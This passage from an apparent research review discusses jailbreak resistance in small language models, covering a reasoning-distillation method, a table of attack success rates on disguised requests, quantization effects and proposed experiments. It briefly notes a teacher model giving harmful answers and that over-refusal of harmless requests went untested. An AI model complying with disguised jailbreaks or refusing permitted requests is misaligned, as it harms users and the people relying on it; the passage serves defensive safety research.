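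The best teachers were models trained to reason, and smaller ones worked better than larger ones. But a teacher with 7 billion parameters was too weak and sometimes gave harmful answers. Shi and colleagues chose one with 14 billion, which DeepSeek had made by distillation.

A student trained this way reasons about every request, which is slow on a phone. Shi and colleagues therefore used 1,500 disguised requests that the original student had failed to refuse as further examples of reasoning. They mixed in 2,750 ordinary tasks and plainly harmful requests with direct replies. The finished models reasoned about roughly 80% of the disguised requests in one test set, at most 4.5% of plainly harmful ones and none of the ordinary questions.

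The table shows attack success rates on that set of disguised requests.

| Model | Before | Trained on refusals | Trained to reason every time | EASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 42.8% | 23.3% | 11.7% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.7% | 18.5% | 11.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5% | 12.7% | 11.1% | 3.4% |

These are large improvements in models whose size did not change. They may be somewhat inflated, because the 1,500 extra examples came from the training half of the same collection, and the AI judge that scored the replies had also filtered the training data. On a different set of jailbreaks, the smallest model did slightly better when it reasoned every time. Shi and colleagues tested harmless use only with ordinary knowledge, common-sense and math questions, which would not reveal whether a model had started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

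### Capacity or the way a model was made

For small models with about a billion parameters or more, safety probably depends more on how developers make the model than on its capacity. At a fixed size, changing the retraining data, the rounding method or the teacher shifted refusal rates by tens of percentage points. Capacity probably matters more below a billion parameters, where the smallest models were much easier to jailbreak even after identical safety training.

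Lin and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between the two kinds of small model. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen2.5-1.5B takes up about 0.75 gigabytes, less than a half-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Quantized with GPTQ, it scored 64% overall for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, while four models of half a billion parameters or fewer scored 45% to 52%. When memory is limited, this result favors compressing a larger model over using a smaller one.

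This comparison is weaker evidence about capacity, because the quantized model still had at least three times as many parameters as the model it was compared with. The overall score is also questionable, since it places the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model well above the 7-billion one, almost entirely because of their fairness scores. The comparison also did not include refusals of harmful requests.

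Researchers could separate the effect of capacity from the effect of how a model is made by building models of several sizes, such as 300 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they would train some models from scratch on ordinary text, distill others from a single teacher, and prune others from a single larger model. They would then give every model the same safety training, with several runs of each kind because chance alone can shift refusal rates by several points. If capacity decides how safe a model is, models of the same size should behave alike regardless of method. If the method matters more, distilled models of different sizes should resemble one another more than they resemble pruned models of their own size.

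Distilling students from two teachers that differ only in their safety training would show how much of a student's caution comes from its teacher. Testing each model at 16 bits and again after several kinds of 4-bit quantization would also show how much of its safety remains on the devices where people run it.
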